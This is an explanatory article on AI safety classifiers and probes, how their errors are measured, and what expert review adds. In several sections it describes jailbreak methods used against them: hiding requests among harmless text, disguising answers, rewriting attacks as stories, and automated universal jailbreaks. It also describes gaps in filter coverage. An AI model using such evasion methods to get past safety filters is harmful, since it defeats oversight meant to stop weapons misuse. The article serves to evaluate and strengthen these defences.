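# Automated safety classifiers and expert verification of AI systems

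## What classifiers and experts are each asked to check

An automated safety classifier is a model that sorts text, or records of what an AI system did, into categories such as harmful or harmless. AI companies use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers in their chatbots and agents, and researchers use them to score how systems behave in safety tests. A classifier can read every message that passes through a service. Specialists in biology, medicine or computer security can read only a tiny fraction of those messages, but they can run an experiment or notice that a fluent answer is wrong. The two kinds of checking produce different evidence, so a good result from one cannot replace a good result from the other.

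Safety classifiers grew out of comment moderation. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google unit, released Perspective, a tool that scored online comments for toxicity, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to evaluate their models' output and clean training data, its engineering lead said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day.

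Comment filters do not distinguish what a user asks a chatbot from what it answers, and each filter enforces one fixed policy. Partly for these reasons, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built a replacement from a language model, described in *Llama Guard* (2023). Llama Guard takes a written policy and a conversation as input, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with any category of violation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, but the chatbot's answer is harmful because it suggests stealing one from a zoo. Developers now call such classifiers guard models. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a verdict on a prompt can lead to blocking, rerouting, logging or further review.

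### Filtering traffic and grading tests

A classifier can serve as a filter or as an automated judge. A filter checks live traffic and immediately determines whether each answer reaches the user. Production filters often work in stages. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a probe that needs little compute over all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. An automated judge is used in testing, away from users. Testers send a system a fixed set of prompts, collect the answers and use the judge to mark each one, which yields a score such as the share of answers that broke the policy.

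*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this sort from MLCommons, a nonprofit benchmarking association. The test gives a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts across 12 categories of hazard. A group of language models judges the answers, because having people rate every answer would not scale and would be hard to repeat. MLCommons keeps the make-up of that group secret. A developer who obtained the judge could install it as a filter, block exactly the answers it would mark down, and get a perfect score with a system that was "less than perfectly safe". If the filter and the judge fail to recognize the same unsafe answers, neither can be used to detect the other's errors on them.

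Both jobs depend on reference labels, the human judgments developers use to train and score a classifier. For Llama Guard, Meta's red team (staff who deliberately try to make systems fail) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. For AILuminate, three raters labelled each sampled answer, and the majority decided the label.

Raters follow a written policy, and policies differ, so a classifier's "harmful" label means harmful under the policy its developers chose. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts these differences among the main weaknesses of existing guard models. For example, a user might mention wanting to hurt themselves and get a warm reply with no link to a health service. Llama Guard's guidelines make that reply a violation, "even if entirely supportive". AILuminate's standard accepts it because the reply does not enable, encourage or endorse self-harm.

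### What experts and reviewers add

Expert verification means having people with relevant domain knowledge check a claim about an AI system. They may rate answers, probe the system or run an experiment. Experts can catch errors that AILuminate's rules allow. Under those rules, annotators judge medical, legal and financial answers on whether they contain advice and carry a disclaimer, and ignore whether the advice is correct. An answer with a wrong drug dose can therefore pass if it has a disclaimer, but a doctor would reject it. MLCommons also commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to annotate answers about suicide, to catch unacceptable ones that an average annotator may miss.

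Pre-deployment testing covers any tests run on a system before its release to users. The testers may be the company's own staff, independent evaluators or a government institute, and they usually combine automated judges with expert work. In a governance review, a committee, regulator or outside body reads the resulting evidence, without necessarily running any tests itself, and decides whether the system can be released and under what conditions.

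### Four questions

The claim that a system is "safe" combines four questions: whether a given output is harmful, what the model can do, whether the safeguards will hold, and whether the system should be released. A classifier directly addresses only the first. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates all four.

A safety classifier takes in text and assigns it a label. When a user asked Fable 5 for help with a cyberattack, a classifier was meant to recognise the request so that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The classifiers did not target only harmful requests. Anthropic set them to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, and acknowledged that they would stop some innocent ones.

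Anthropic needed laboratory data to find out what the model can do. It asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, and compared the predictions with unpublished experimental results on candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models. A harm classifier would find nothing to flag in the predictions themselves, but their accuracy worried Anthropic because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

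A classifier's labels cannot show whether the safeguards hold, because a successful attack is an exchange that the classifier let through, so people have to search for attacks themselves. Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets past safeguards on most target questions in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one within a brief initial period. That progress makes the bounty result less reassuring, because hours of failed attempts are weak evidence unless the testers are as skilled as the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

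The decision to release a model can rest on evidence that experts find hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, treats the model as capable of helping with the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons. It places the model below the threshold for novel ones, but calls this a "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models. Anthropic then released the model to everyone as Fable 5, with the classifiers on, and to a small group of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with some of them off. Labels alone could not determine that arrangement, so someone had to weigh the value to cyber defenders against possible misuse, and the nuisance of false alarms against the drawbacks of waiting for better filters.

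Automated judges help with the other questions, for instance by counting how many of 10,000 attempted attacks succeeded. But people choose the attacks and decide how many successes are too many.

### Hazards, risks and high stakes

Ghosh and colleagues follow the OECD in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. They add that their categories are for sorting hazardous content, not for assessing the risk of actual harm. Classifier labels in general also identify only hazards. To assess the risk, someone has to know who is likely to ask, what else that person would need to cause harm, and how bad the outcome could be.

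Safety risks concern harm to people from what a system says or does, such as encouraging self-harm or helping to build a weapon. Security risks involve an attacker, who may use the system to break into other computers or attack the system itself, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it will read. Privacy risks concern the exposure of personal information. AILuminate counts an answer as a privacy violation if it contains sensitive, non-public details that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, log-in credentials or a bank account number. The categories overlap, since a leaked password exposes personal information that an attacker can use to break into an account.

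A setting is high-stakes when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the harmful events are rare, and adversaries have a motive to cause them. If harm is irreversible, developers can't rely on the usual approach of releasing a product and fixing what breaks. If harmful events are rare, developers have few real cases to train on or test against, so a good average score may be almost no evidence of how a system handles the cases that matter. AILuminate's prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic knowledge of safety measures, but adversaries adapt, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who tailored attacks to a particular model would draw out a substantially higher share of unsafe answers.

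Biology and cybersecurity have all of these features, and they are also dual use, so a security professional and a criminal may send the identical request. Many classifiers receive only the text, so they cannot tell the two apart.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful according to the reference labels. The base rate, the share of harmful cases before any screening, is then 10%.

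| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Classifier passes it | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, here 45 / 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 10 / 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 90 / 135, or about 67%. So one flag in three is wrong even though the false positive rate is only 5%, and precision drops further as harmful cases get rarer, even if both error rates stay the same. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure here, because this classifier gets 94.5% of cases right and one that never flagged anything would still get 90%.

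The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags rightly or wrongly, is 13.5%. Companies often publish flag rates because they can compute them without knowing which flags were mistaken. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. At that flag rate, fewer than 5% of sessions can have a false alarm, but the rate doesn't give the precision or the number of misses.

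Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. Llama Guard's score, for instance, comes from the probability it assigns to its first word, "safe" or "unsafe". A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. The designers of AILuminate's judge accepted many false positives to keep false negatives low. At any threshold, error rates measured in validation may change under distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from the validation cases.

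### Measuring how far raters agree

The reference labels in the table count as the truth, which is fair only if people applying the same policy would label the same cases the same way. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent raters do so. The percentage of cases on which they agree is the obvious measure, but it is badly misleading when most cases are harmless.

Take two raters who each read 100 answers. Both call 88 of them harmless and both call 2 harmful. They split on the remaining 10, five in each direction. Raw agreement is 90%. But each rater called 93 answers harmless and 7 harmful, and two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 87%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the room above chance the raters actually filled:

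kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On Cohen's scale, 0.23 is "fair". McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, considers that scale too lenient for health research and regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate. The raw counts support McHugh's view, since the raters agreed on 2 of the 12 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

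Real data show the same gap. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormalities in biological samples, with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a more extreme case. Eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item of the checklist, which is for psychiatric admissions, but Fleiss's kappa (the version for three or more raters) was 0.027 because nearly all the responses were the same.

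Kappa can also understate agreement. It corrects for chance by assuming that raters guess independently on every item, which trained raters mostly don't do. McHugh advises reporting both kappa and percent agreement. When harms are rare, a low kappa may mean that the raters disagree about what counts as harm, or that the sample has too few harmful cases to tell. Adding more harmful cases would show which explanation is right.

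For scores on a scale, such as severity from 1 to 10, researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases rather than error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give an example with a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8, which gives a reliability of 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. They call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.9 excellent. A low ICC, like a low kappa, may only mean that the cases hardly differed. The ICC has ten forms, and those for the average of several raters generally give higher values than those for a single rater, so a panel's ICC does not apply to one reviewer working alone.

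## How a classifier screens live traffic

Anthropic uses a filter to guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wrote down what the filter should block and allow, and language models generated training examples to match. Human raters did not label most of the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the January 2026 version in enough detail to follow an exchange through it.

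While Claude writes an answer, a very small classifier called a probe scores the model's internal activity. Most exchanges score low and continue. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the question and the answer so far, and a weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the system cuts the answer off. Each part replaced an earlier one that was too weak or too expensive.

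### From written rules to training examples

An operator can change Llama Guard's rules by editing the policy text it receives with each conversation. Anthropic's filter instead learns its policy during training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built the first version, call this policy a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists harmful categories and harmless ones from the same subject. In their chemical-weapons example, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless list reduces refusals, because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry would tend to flag all chemistry.

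A "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, writes questions across all the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreak styles. It also prompts a model to invent new attacks for training, and mixes in ordinary harmless text, which for the 2025 version came from contractors rather than users.

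Generating training data from written rules makes the filter fairly quick to update, because developers can change the rules, generate new data and retrain the classifier. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier after experts commented on a rewritten constitution, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the labels depend less directly on human judgment, since a synthetic label mainly reflects the instruction given to the generating model. If that model is wrong about what a dangerous procedure looks like, the classifier can inherit the mistake, and kappa can't detect it because no raters labeled the data.

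### Reading the answer together with its question

The 2025 version used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another that checked only the model's answer, updating its score after every token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots display answers as they write them, so a filter that waited for the last word would either delay the whole answer or act too late. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had held back from training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

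Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by scattering it among harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the question. These attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers can probably find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

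Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then repeatedly checks the answer alongside the prompt as the answer is being written. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request for a disguise. The change needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing prompt classifier worked well when the developers gave it the answer too. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, since a larger model had to read every answer.

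To compare the versions, Anthropic paid outside red teamers to extract answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions and those answers each score at least half as high as an unguarded model's on a checklist of technical details. Red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

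### A cheap first stage

A cascade saves compute by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on the exchanges the first flags. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't disrupt the user, so developers can set that stage's threshold low and accept many false positives. A false negative is more serious because the exchange never reaches the stronger classifier. Anthropic therefore set the threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from its internal red teaming.

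In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that cost. Most of the money went to quick checks of harmless conversations, so a cheaper second stage would have saved little more.

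The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, because an updated, more efficient second-stage model would have cut compute threefold by itself.

### A probe on the model's activations

To get a nearly free first stage, Anthropic reused work that Claude was already doing. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it needs in order to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results:

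zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

probability of harm = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, joined from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The score zₜ is a logit, so zero means harmful and harmless are equally likely, and a higher score means harmful is more likely. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

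A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. In training, the probe therefore works with the average over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

When the classifier averages its scores over a window of tokens, only a run of suspicious tokens can keep the score high for long. In live use, Anthropic replaces this window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

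The labels pose a harder problem. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph of chemistry, and only one of them goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training sees that paragraph once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless", so it pushes the probability there towards 50%, even though the paragraph is innocent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a weighted loss, the loss being the penalty that training tries to reduce:

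loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(sₜ))

wₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when the predicted probability is close to the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and large when the prediction is confident and wrong. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and grow steeply with the score. The temperature τ controls how steeply, and Anthropic set it to 1.

For example, if an exchange has three scored positions and the probe gives −3, −3 and +3, the weights are about 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. Nearly all the penalty therefore depends on the last position.

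| Label of the whole exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

The probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs nearly the full penalty, however many correct low scores surround it. This suits the filter, because a single flag blocks the rest of an answer. The weighting has to be asymmetric because giving extra weight to every confident score, high or low, would penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

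Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most. With activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a full classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

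### Combining the two scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the second-stage classifier does not simply overrule it. The system adds the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, which leans towards harmless. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the combined score is +0.65, which leans towards harmful.

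Keeping the probe's score in the sum helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking of exchanges matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than another text-reading classifier's did, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text-reading classifiers. The developers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to report the results, which usually makes results look better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the choice of weights probably mattered little.

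### A month of real traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a filter scores real exchanges alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had rolled out its current filtering system earlier that year.

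The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic has described it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". The figure is therefore a flag rate, and some of those 50 exchanges may have been real attempts to get weapons information. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%. As with Fable 5's flag rate, the precision and the number of misses are unknown.

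Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the filter. The raw counts are worth having next to the rates.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Count behind the rate | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
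| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the new filter needs less computing. The 3.5% is a share of the old filter's computing, and Anthropic says the new filter uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the chatbot itself.

The refusal rate fell less than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but a later version of the previous-generation system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the filter needed and, if anything, slightly increased refusals. Some sources cite a refusal rate of 0.036% because a conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the cascade without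 the probe as the production system.

### How much the red teaming shows

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is based on this demanding definition. The same paper also gives the usual definition, which requires answers to only most of the target questions. The one vulnerability arguably meets that definition, since it produced more than five answers out of eight.

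The counts are also too small to rank the four systems. If the production system were as easy to break per query as the last-generation system, it would still do this well by chance about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier, the figure is about one in four. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last-generation system, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in twenty. So reading answers together with questions probably helps, but these numbers don't show whether adding the probe made the filter harder to break.

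Even that calculation assumes the campaigns are comparable, but Anthropic changed the rules between them. For the two later systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes. It also stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. Better rewards and guidance should make attackers more effective. But attackers may also use more queries when these aren't deducted from an allowance, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries even if the filter had not improved.

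An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded. For each question, language models drew up a checklist of technical details from an unguarded model's answers, then counted how many of those details a red teamer's answer contained. But an answer can contain many of the right details and still fail in a laboratory.

### Attacks from outside the bounty programme

The bounty programme found no attack that got answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had automatically produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions as well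 as screening each one.

Anthropic later built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the system matched or beat the best human submission on all eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Hours of human effort are therefore a weaker measure of a filter's strength than they were in 2025, because a capable attacker no longer has to work by hand.

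A filter can also fail because of a software error or a gap in coverage. During red teaming of the prototype for the 2025 version, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A much larger gap left some traffic unscreened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A vulnerability rate measured only on screened traffic cannot reflect such a gap.

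### The probes built for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models at about the same time, but to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use activations from the prompt but not the answer, and from one layer in the middle of the model instead of all layers. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

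Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, but training probes on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The developers therefore trained mostly on short prompts and hoped the probes would also work on long ones, but simple designs did not. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt will barely register one harmful request among many lines of harmless code. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages scores over 10-token windows and uses the highest average.

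| Test set | Simple averaging probe | Attention probe (earlier design) | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False positives: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False negatives: short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
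| False negatives: attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| False negatives: attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Keeping the highest score can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because they offer more chances for a stray high score. One variant caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. This is a clear case of distribution shift, and a test on short prompts alone would not have revealed it. The averaging probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts, which might have looked tolerable, but it missed almost every attack in long prompts.

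Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting each kind of error. A false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false positive on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a miss. Attacks are rare, so a filter that often interrupted ordinary users would soon be unusable. Because of this weighting, the selected probe's overall test error of 2.64% mostly reflects how often it wrongly flags harmless traffic, not the share of attacks that get through.

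Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange or escalate it, while the probe in Google's experimental cascade could also flag a prompt on its own. Google's probe cleared prompts that scored below a lower threshold, flagged those above an upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain prompts, about 8% of the total, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either alone. Another setting of the cascade still made fewer than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google's cascade would also flag a harmless prompt with a very high probe score without further review, whereas Anthropic's design would send it to the larger classifier.

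The miss rates of the two companies' probes are not comparable because the subjects and the tests differ. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, and the selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks. Flash, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe, still missed about one in five.

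## False alarms, misses and rare harms

When Google's developers set the thresholds for their probes, they gave one false alarm on ordinary traffic the same weight as ten missed attacks. Every company that runs a filter makes a similar trade-off, even if it doesn't write down the weights. When harmful exchanges are very rare, even a classifier with very low error rates will be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

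### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. That false positive rate is about the highest that Anthropic's January 2026 filter could have had on real traffic.

true positives = 100 × 0.95 = 95 per day

false positives = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000 per day

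precision = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The classifier would flag about 5,000 harmless exchanges a day and 95 harmful ones, or about 53 false alarms for every real one. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 425 hours a day, the work of 53 people on eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the false alarms, they would pass on about 100 harmless exchanges, more than the 95 harmful ones.

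Most of the classifier's flags are wrong because harmful exchanges are so rare. Only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, but the classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000. To make half the flags correct, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate about fiftyfold, to about one in 100,000. On a test set in which half the cases are harmful, more than 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, so precision on a balanced test does not predict precision in use.

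The operator can raise precision by raising the threshold. The table below models the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges as two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one of the thresholds reproduces the example.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False alarms per day | Precision | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 | 62,000 | 0.16% | 5,200 |
| As in the example | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 425 |
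| Higher | 83 | 320 | 21% | 33 |
| Higher still | 67 | 34 | 66% | 8 |

Catching 83 harmful exchanges instead of 95 removes about 94% of the false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. In 10 million exchanges, 5,000 false alarms are a small nuisance if a flag only means that a weaker model answers. But a precision of 1.9% would be indefensible without a human check if a flag meant a suspended account or a report to the police. Real scores also don't follow bell curves so neatly, and attackers try to make harmful exchanges score like harmless ones.

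Decision theory gives a break-even point. If p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

An operator that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Most of its flags may then be wrong even though the threshold is right. The rule depends on a believable estimate of that chance, but there are so few real cases of harm that developers can't easily check whether items scored at 1 in 10,000 are harmful about that often.

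### Working back from the flag rate

Operators know their flag rate and would like to know the true prevalence of harmful exchanges, which is another name for the base rate. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction, which they devised for medical screening. It starts from the fact that the flag rate mixes correct flags with wrong ones:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

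The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches. Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The formula works well when harm is common. If a classifier flags 13.5% of exchanges, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated share of harmful exchanges is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10%. If the operator wrongly believes that the false positive rate is 5.1%, the estimate only falls to 9.9%.

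The same relative error ruins the estimate for the chatbot with 10 million exchanges. Its flag rate is 0.05095%.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated harmful exchanges per day |
|---|---|
| 0.049% | 205 |
| 0.050% (the true rate) | 100 |
| 0.051% | −5 |

The arithmetic is correct, even though it gives an impossible negative number of harmful exchanges. Nearly all the flags are false positives, so the estimate is a small difference between two almost equal numbers. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 19 million exchanges that it knew to be harmless. Checking them at five minutes each would take 1.6 million hours. A change in what users ask about, such as at the start of a school term, could easily shift the rate by more than 0.001 percentage points.

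Even if the assumed false positive rate were exactly right, chance could easily put the estimate for a single day anywhere between about −45 and 245. Averaging over several months would reduce this variation but would not correct an error in the assumed rate.

For rare harms, reading a sample of the flagged exchanges is a better method. Reviewers who judge them correctly will find that about 1.9% are harmful, and multiplying that share by the number of flags gives the 95 catches. The five misses are harder to find because they are among the 9,994,905 unflagged exchanges.

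### When testers find no failures

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. The rule of three shows how much they can conclude. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

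(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers spend about 250 hours reading 3,000 unflagged exchanges and find none harmful, they can conclude only that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged exchanges are harmful. In the example, that would allow up to 10,000 misses a day. To show that there are fewer than ten a day, reviewers would have to read about 3 million exchanges without finding a harmful one.

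The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that they resemble the cases the conclusion is about. A random sample of traffic can meet these conditions, but red teaming breaks them. Attackers learn from each unsuccessful attempt, so their five-hundredth may be far more likely to succeed than their first. A thousand variations on one bad idea may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Attackers also choose their attempts, so anyone who finds a method that works can keep using it, and a low average failure rate across all attempts offers little protection.

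Fable 5's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit for those testers of 0.3% an hour, or one universal jailbreak in about 330 hours. The limit doesn't carry over to other groups of testers, as the UK AI Security Institute showed by making early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

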